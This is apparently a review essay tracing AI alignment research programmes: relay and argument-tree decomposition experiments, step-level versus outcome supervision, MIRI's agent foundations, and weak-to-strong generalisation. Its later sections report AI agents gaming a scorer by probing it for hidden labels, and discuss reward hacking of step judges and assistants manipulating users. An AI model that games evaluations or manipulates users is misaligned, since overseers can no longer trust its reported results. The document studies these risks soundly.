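*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes relays in which each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, and then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A relay ended when a player found the right answer. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

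The longest relay had 41 players. A one-line bug survived to the end because the program had grown too complex for anyone to find it in ten minutes. One player recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read them. The same player made the most progress on work that made sense by itself. For one problem, the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could write without understanding the rest.

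The low success rate is weaker evidence against decomposition than it looks. Each problem would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. The 48 hours spent on 40 problems average 72 minutes each, so the average relay stopped before using much more time than one person might have needed. Fifteen of the relays had five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

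### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's last experiments with people broke arguments into a proper tree. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. If the judges thought any step was weak, the whole argument failed.

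The researchers analysed 49 of these arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim were guessing. When judges evaluated full arguments step by step, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose only after seeing the data how to combine the judges' estimates. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

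Adding subclaims made no clear difference, since judges did almost as well (65%) with quotations placed directly under the main claim. This matters because amplification depends on deeper trees solving harder problems. Ought hoped that trees five levels deep would eventually work on whole collections of books, but its experiment went only two levels deep.

The mistakes show what kind of task resists splitting. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review calls the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which seems to support this, but remarks elsewhere suggest that they are adults. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review, the problem is that

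P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim is likely given the quotation alone but very unlikely given the full text. The opposing expert could quote only 200 characters, but the context that corrected the impression was sometimes spread over 5,000. Judges also often failed to notice that some necessary evidence was missing, and the opposing expert couldn't point this out because there was nothing to quote.

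True claims failed for similar reasons. A reviewer might make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without any single sentence showing it. Ought thought larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but it moved on to building Elicit.

### Summarising whole books

OpenAI tried decomposition on a task that was easy to split. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words, far more than it could take in at once. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book.

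People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They did not have to read the book, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. The same kind of feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also received these scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

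Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries of parts, because errors built up from one level to the next. EleutherAI, an open research group, found a similar pattern when it gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems, where a single wrong step was enough to spoil the answer. When GPT-3 worked in stages, it was right 66% of the time with one level of nesting and 17% with three, compared with 15% and 2% when it answered directly.

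Missing context caused errors that more careful work on each part could not have fixed. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that chapter summaries would leave out small details that matter only in combination, such as signs of growing love or resentment. Ought had run into the same problem with film reviews.

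The project continued OpenAI's earlier work and was not a revival. Christiano and Jan Leike managed it, and the paper describes iterated amplification as a direct inspiration. The paper also cites Ought on the open question of which tasks can be split. It could not answer that question because a fixed program did the splitting, so nobody had to work out which subquestions to ask.

### Supervising steps instead of results

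In April 2022 Ought argued that developers should supervise how a system reaches its results, not just the results. Later that year DeepMind published what it believed was the first experiment to compare the two kinds of supervision. The paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), cites Ought's argument and the 2018 papers on amplification and debate, and Geoffrey Irving was a co-author, so DeepMind did not reach the idea independently.

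Researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems. Some versions learned from solutions that people wrote, and others only from whether the final answer was right. In some tests, a reward model, which predicts whether a solution is correct, helped choose among 96 attempts. People then looked for faulty reasoning in the solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | How it chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
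|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models that learned from written solutions got the final answer right about as often as models trained only on final answers, but used faulty reasoning much less often. One model trained only on final answers correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days, but stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

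Much of this benefit did not require anyone to label steps. The reward model trained on final answers agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. It had probably learned to check the reasoning because that was easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not happen outside mathematics. Bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other tasks bad behaviour can improve the result.

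Their safety argument concerns those other tasks. An assistant trained to maximise how satisfied its users say they are over several months could score well by nudging them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, without waiting to see what it leads to, the nudge earns no reward for a later rise in satisfaction, which removes this incentive to manipulate users. The experiment could not test this because school mathematics problems involve no user to manipulate.

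OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and harder mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model trained on those labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

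Lightman and colleagues took the comparison from DeepMind's paper, so Ought's argument reached them at least indirectly. They too thought that rewarding steps could make models safer, since it rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver. Training the solver against it would have reinforced any solutions that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

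### Answering subquestions separately

Checking a model's written steps is of little use if the model reached its answer some other way. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested whether decomposition would make the steps better reflect how the model reached its answer. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, a model could ask when each band formed. In one version, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single text. In another, called factored decomposition, a fresh copy of the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original question.

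The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They added mistakes to the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, and in a separate test had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in a single text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
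| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering the subquestions separately helped most against the influence of the user's suggestion, which makes sense because the copies answering them never saw it. But it also lost much of the accuracy gained from ordinary reasoning. The model was right 79.7% of the time with examples but no written reasoning, and factored decomposition kept only a third of the improvement that ordinary reasoning made on that figure.

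The results from planted mistakes are harder to interpret. If the answer changes, the model was using its written steps, which is what someone checking them would want. But a real mistake is then also more likely to make the answer wrong, as in GPT-3's arithmetic. An overseer may have to accept some of this fragility, because a system's steps explain little if it reaches the right answer regardless of what they contain.

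This is the clearest revival of Ought's programme. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite both Ought and OpenAI's amplification paper, and they wanted to let people check the reasoning behind an answer. All but one of them worked at Anthropic, where several were also restarting research on debate. They tested one model on fairly short questions, and couldn't say whether training would reduce the loss of accuracy.

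### Wentworth's objection and the replies

In an August 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the relay results were predictable, because anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows that people split intellectual work badly. He called the post a rant and said his considered views were kinder.

Wentworth compared amplification to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies perform badly even when their staff mean well, because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one job stops and another starts. In his example, a business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law usually draft a worse contract together than an owner who also knew the law would draft alone. He also worried that in a large tree the most persuasive messages would be passed upwards, whether or not they were true.

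He accepted that some work, such as factory production, splits well. But a safety method based on splitting has to handle nearly every important subproblem, and a single subproblem that people can't split might spoil the whole result. He thought the successful papers he had seen had chosen easy tasks and fixed the splits in advance, which is a fair description of OpenAI's book summaries.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that AI systems differ from office workers. Employees have their own aims, while copies of one model could all be trying to do the task. A company has to train each employee, but a developer can teach one model an elaborate way of working and then copy it. Amplification could also imitate far larger organisations than any existing one, since if each worker asks two subquestions and the process repeats 100 times, the result approximates 2^100 workers.

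Wentworth accepted the point about teaching one model and copying it. He was less convinced that having many copies would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he expected models trained to imitate people to share people's failings. Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that economists mostly explain why organisations are inefficient by conflicting interests, which copies might not have. Wentworth answered that even people who agree on their aims struggle to work out what each task requires and whose work mattered. One reader supported him with the example of their housemates, who trusted each other completely but spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating infection rules, until they agreed to charge each other for the risks they took.

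Shah had also expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he estimated that a hard problem might take more than 250 hours in ten-minute turns, or 1,500 players. That is five times as long as Ought's volunteers spent on all 40 problems. He was more hopeful about easier problems, and later said that 30-minute turns might have worked much better. If a supporter of the idea and a critic both expected the relay to fail, its failure did little to show which of them was right.

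Later experiments with models partly support both Wentworth and Shah. The *Pride and Prejudice* mistake shows that splitting a task loses context, as Wentworth said. Shah was right that models are easy to instruct, since Anthropic's models needed only 14 worked examples to learn how to split questions, while Ought's players had to invent their own methods. But Shah's case depends on large trees in which the models choose the subquestions, and none of these experiments tested one.

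### Step-by-step supervision after reasoning models

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final result, for instance by running code. This avoids the need for human labels on the steps and a learned judge that could be fooled, both of which are usually needed to reward the steps themselves.

Researchers have found several problems with learned judges of steps:

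- People's labels are reliable but expensive, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.
- The judges often fail on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they do worse outside the two standard sets of mathematics problems, and worse than general models asked to criticise each step.
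- Models trained against such judges can learn to exploit their errors. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore considers it risky to use them as the main source of reward.

Two pieces of work from 2026 weaken Ought's argument that supervising steps would reduce reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that using a learned judge for steps brings back the weakness that automatic checks had removed from judging results. In its debate experiments, DeepMind tried to prevent reward hacking with numbered steps and failed.

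One response is to let a program check the steps as well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks each operation against a declared description of its inputs and outputs. Such a check is harder to fool than a model's evaluation, but it can only catch mistakes that someone has specified formally.

Another approach is to reward only the final verdict and hope that the model also gets better at checking the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to reason about a solution and then predict whether its outcome is correct. To predict well, the model has to get better at finding bad steps. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2022, also in mathematics, and their warning that it might not hold in other subjects still applies.

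Judging steps may be most useful where a result is slow or expensive to check. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a written laboratory procedure as well as the whole procedure, and others have built similar systems for science and medicine. A biologist could use such a system to find a mistake before running the experiment. This is close to what Ought wanted Elicit to do, but a model now makes the judgement, and Ought wanted people to be able to check it.

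### Agents that delegate to copies of themselves

AI agents now often hand parts of a job to other copies of the same model. This resembles the organisation in Ought's thought experiment, but whether it is safer depends on how developers train the agents and who checks the parts.

Delegation probably brings some of the benefit that Anthropic measured, because a copy that sees only its own subtask can't be swayed by a misleading remark elsewhere in the conversation. But Ought wanted each part to be small enough for a person to check, and an agent's subtask may involve hours of programming. Copies that all want to finish the task will waste less effort on office politics, but Shah's point about shared aims could also work against safety, because the copies may cooperate on a bad aim if they share one.

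Training matters more, because if developers reward a team of agents for its final result, every copy learns whatever helped to produce that result, including any manipulation. Splitting the work does not remove this incentive. Rewarding individual actions might, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. An action that succeeds by manipulating someone would then still earn a good score. Uesato and colleagues had observed that feedback on each step can still be feedback on outcomes if the person giving it judges the steps by their results.

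The technique of judging steps has spread much further than the claim that it improves safety. DeepMind and Anthropic took up both in 2022 and 2023, but most recent work on the technique aims to make models more accurate, and tends to credit the mathematics papers of those years instead of Ought. Ought's more basic question, whether accuracy keeps rising as trees get deeper, is now much easier to study. Ought published its film-review arguments with the judges' explanations, and models could now judge thousands of such steps in trees far deeper than two levels.

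## Two other programmes continued elsewhere: agent foundations and weak-to-strong generalisation

Debate and task decomposition grew out of the same ideas and involved many of the same people, so their histories may not be typical. Two other programmes moved to new groups in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended its work on agent foundations because its leaders no longer expected results in time. Most of the people behind weak-to-strong generalisation left OpenAI after a dispute about priorities and resources.

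### Why MIRI ended agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including how they form beliefs, make decisions and trust one another. Textbook theories usually place the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game. A real AI system is part of the world and far too small to hold a complete model of it. Researchers want a theory that covers such systems, so that engineers could predict how a very capable one would behave after it had learned a great deal or modified itself.

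In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said its focus on agent foundations began in 2013. From 2017 to 2020, it gave priority to other projects that needed more engineering. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that this newer push had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back its alignment research as a whole around that time. Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale.

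By 2024 MIRI's main aim was an international agreement to halt the development of AI smarter than people. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team, but AI was advancing quickly and they increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in nine years.

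Lack of money doesn't explain the decision, since MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for about two years. It considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding, but rejected both.

One reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would stop sponsoring the kind of research a pause is meant to allow time for. A commenter from MIRI replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the commenter was glad the work existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the team and concluding that the researchers would be better off somewhere that believed in their work.

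They did not yet have such a place to go. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written that August, Abram Demski reported having been out of a job for over a month, with no funding yet. The decision, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year.

### Agent foundations at Resolution and elsewhere

The team moved to Resolution in 2026. Its five initial members include Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both from MIRI, so the programme's own researchers carried it over. They are working on how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

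Gillen, who is also on the team, accepts much of MIRI's reasoning. He thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks efforts to slow AI development above most technical safety work. But he still sees value in gradual progress, and the team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up its research. MIRI's case for stopping depended on theory being slow compared with AI progress, so that case would be weaker if AI made theorists much faster. Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help.

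Other researchers have kept working on how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for it to model. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each complete hypothesis on a list, and the usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that leave some details unspecified. Suppose a hypothesis says only that a coin lands heads at least 60% of the time, and the agent can choose between a certain $5 and a bet that pays $10 on heads. The bet is worth at least $6 on average. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the option with the highest worst-case average payoff, so it takes the bet without needing to know the exact probability.

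ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, reported in its 2024 mid-year update that a researcher had applied a version of this theory to the interpretation of quantum physics. It also reported that scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had studied "haggling", a proposed way for infra-Bayesian agents to learn in repeated games. Each agent starts with high demands and lowers them until the agents settle on an outcome, ideally one where no agent could do better without another doing worse.

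This is early theoretical work, and it isn't independent of the original programme. Gillen lists infra-Bayesianism as part of the MIRI-adjacent tradition that Resolution wants to continue. There is little sign that researchers unconnected to that tradition have taken up agent foundations the way Bowman's group took up debate.

### How a weak model can teach a stronger one

Weak-to-strong generalisation came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what a strong model learns from a supervisor whose judgements are poor, whereas debate tries to improve those judgements. They hoped that the strong model already had the relevant knowledge and needed only to learn which task people wanted it to do.

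Small models took the place of people in the experiment:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

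If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model reaches 75% after learning from it, and the copy of the large model trained on correct answers reaches 90%, PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the large model does no better than the small one, and 1 means it does as well as the copy trained on correct answers.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

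| Task | Gap recovered by simple training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Results were worst on the task most like real alignment training. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

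Two methods improved the results, though neither worked on every task. The first encouraged the student during training to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The second, which helped in chess, used models of intermediate size, each teaching the next.

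When the gap between the models was large, the student often became more accurate at first, then less accurate as it learned to copy the supervisor's errors. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in DeepMind's RLAIF runs. In both cases, a developer would need correct answers to know when to stop training. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

That may not hold when the supervisors are people. A future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and could easily predict what a person would say, mistakes included. GPT-4's training did much less to teach it the mistakes a small model makes. Its training text also contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, so its knowledge might be easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues acknowledged both problems. Their approach also depends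 on the kind of generalisation that Irving expected to fail around human level.

### The Superalignment team breaks up

OpenAI called the paper a new research direction. The company released code with it and announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers (OpenAI, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, 2023). OpenAI disbanded the team five months later.

Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawfare quotes him as saying that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing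 power, but sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never received that much.

On 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. Some work on weak-to-strong generalisation may have continued there, but the programme had lost most of its leading people. Fortune (2024) reported that Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, all main authors on the 2023 paper, had also left by August.

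None of the reasons Leike gave for leaving OpenAI concerned weak-to-strong generalisation. He joined Anthropic before the end of May and said his new team would work on it, along with scalable oversight and automated alignment research (Fortune (2024)).

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner. The paper compared people with AI agents at improving performance gap recovered (PGR) on a set of chatbot preferences, the kind of task on which OpenAI had done worst. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

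The 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some also cheated. An agent could find the correct label for an example by changing its prediction for that example alone and seeing whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

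Tests on other subjects are better evidence. After some adjustment of its settings, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding score was about twice what people had achieved. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. The team also tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems, but the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of doing so.

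Several of the methods relied heavily on what the student already knew. One that scored 0.93 searched the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that might separate true answers from false ones. It then needed the supervisor to indicate which side of the pattern was "true", and gave more weight to examples where the supervisor and the pattern agreed. This fits the original hope that the student already has the knowledge. But if the student's idea of a good answer differed from what people wanted, a supervisor with so little influence might not correct it.

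In August 2026 Anthropic used similar agents on ten measurable alignment failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The study continues the plan to automate alignment research more than it continues the work on weak supervisors.

### Follow-up work by other groups

Other researchers began working on weak-to-strong generalisation before OpenAI closed the team. By February 2024 Guo and colleagues were applying the idea to image models. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites their work among many follow-ups. Others cover trustworthiness, misleading patterns in the data and the mathematics of why the effect occurs, and one combines weak-to-strong generalisation with debate.

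Some of the newest methods pass on what a small model has learned without making the larger one imitate it. *Allspark* (2026) describes one such method, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The researchers first improve the small model by reinforcement learning, then let the large model write its own answers and reward it for text that became more likely in the small model during that training. If the small model's probability of some text rose from 10% to 20%, the reward is log(0.20/0.10), or about 0.69. If it fell from 20% to 10%, the reward is about −0.69. The large model therefore learns from how training changed the small one, and does not have to copy its limitations.

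*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026) still describes weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the gap. Its method also uses a verifier to check the large model's answers during training. That is useful for making models better at mathematics, but Burns and colleagues were interested in tasks where nobody could check the answers.

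### Why some programmes resumed sooner

| Programme | Why the first group stopped | Gap | Who resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (OpenAI) | A technical obstacle, followed by departures | 16 months between OpenAI's last report and NYU's first paper | Irving at DeepMind, and newcomers at NYU and Anthropic |
| Task decomposition (Ought) | Experiments it could not interpret | More than three years, not counting Elicit | Mostly newcomers, at Anthropic |
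| Agent foundations (MIRI) | Doubt that results would come in time | About two years without a shared home | Members of the original team |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation (OpenAI) | Departures over priorities and resources | None | Leike and Kirchner at Anthropic, and many other groups |

Of the four programmes, only debate stopped after its researchers found a precise flaw in the method. OpenAI does not seem to have rejected weak-to-strong generalisation on scientific grounds, so the later work can't show that such a judgement was wrong. Losing the researchers may still have been a serious management mistake.

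In every case except Ought's, someone from the original group helped restart the work, so debate's dependence on Irving is fairly typical. Debate is less typical in that it attracted newcomers even though the published record described an unsolved problem.

How quickly new groups took up a programme probably depended more on how easy its experiments were to run than on why the first group stopped. Anyone with two models and a set of labelled questions can study weak-to-strong generalisation. OpenAI supplied the code, and performance gap recovered (PGR) gives researchers a clear score to beat. In 2020 a debate experiment needed paid people and months of work. Agent foundations has no comparable score, and newcomers have to learn a lot of theory before contributing. Four cases are too few to establish this explanation, and AI companies were spending much more on research by 2024 than in 2020,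 which could also account for some of the difference.

### The programmes nobody revived

These four cases can't show how often dropping a programme is a mistake, because the list includes only programmes that were revived. Suppose safety groups drop 100 programmes, 20 of them too early. Outsiders later revive 10 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. Of the 14 revived programmes, 10 (71%) were dropped too early, compared with 20% of all the dropped programmes.

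Assuming that the true figure is always much lower would not correct for this either. If 50 of the 100 decisions had been premature, and outsiders had revived 10 of those programmes and 4 of the others, the list of revivals would look the same. Telling these situations apart would require information about the 86 programmes that nobody revived.

Revival is also weak evidence that a programme deserved to continue, because it depends on whether someone still believes in the idea and can find a job or a grant to pursue it. Irving, Leike and Demski all found such support, though Demski's case shows how uncertain it can be. An equally good programme whose researchers moved into another field might leave only a few old reports.

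MIRI's engineering-heavy projects of 2017 to 2020 may never have been revived. MIRI judged that they had largely failed, and Gillen does not list them among the work his team wants to build on. If MIRI was right, stopping them should count as a good decision, but the projects are easy to overlook because nobody has produced new results to discuss.

Failed attempts are often missing from the record too. Wen and colleagues note that researchers typically publish their final successes and leave out promising ideas that they tried hard to make work but couldn't. Automated researchers could help because their logs record failed attempts by default.

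A fairer study would list the methods that safety groups were pursuing in a particular year, such as 2019, and trace each one. Researchers would still have to guess whether the abandoned methods could have worked. A funder could reduce the guesswork by paying for small new trials of a few of them, chosen at random.
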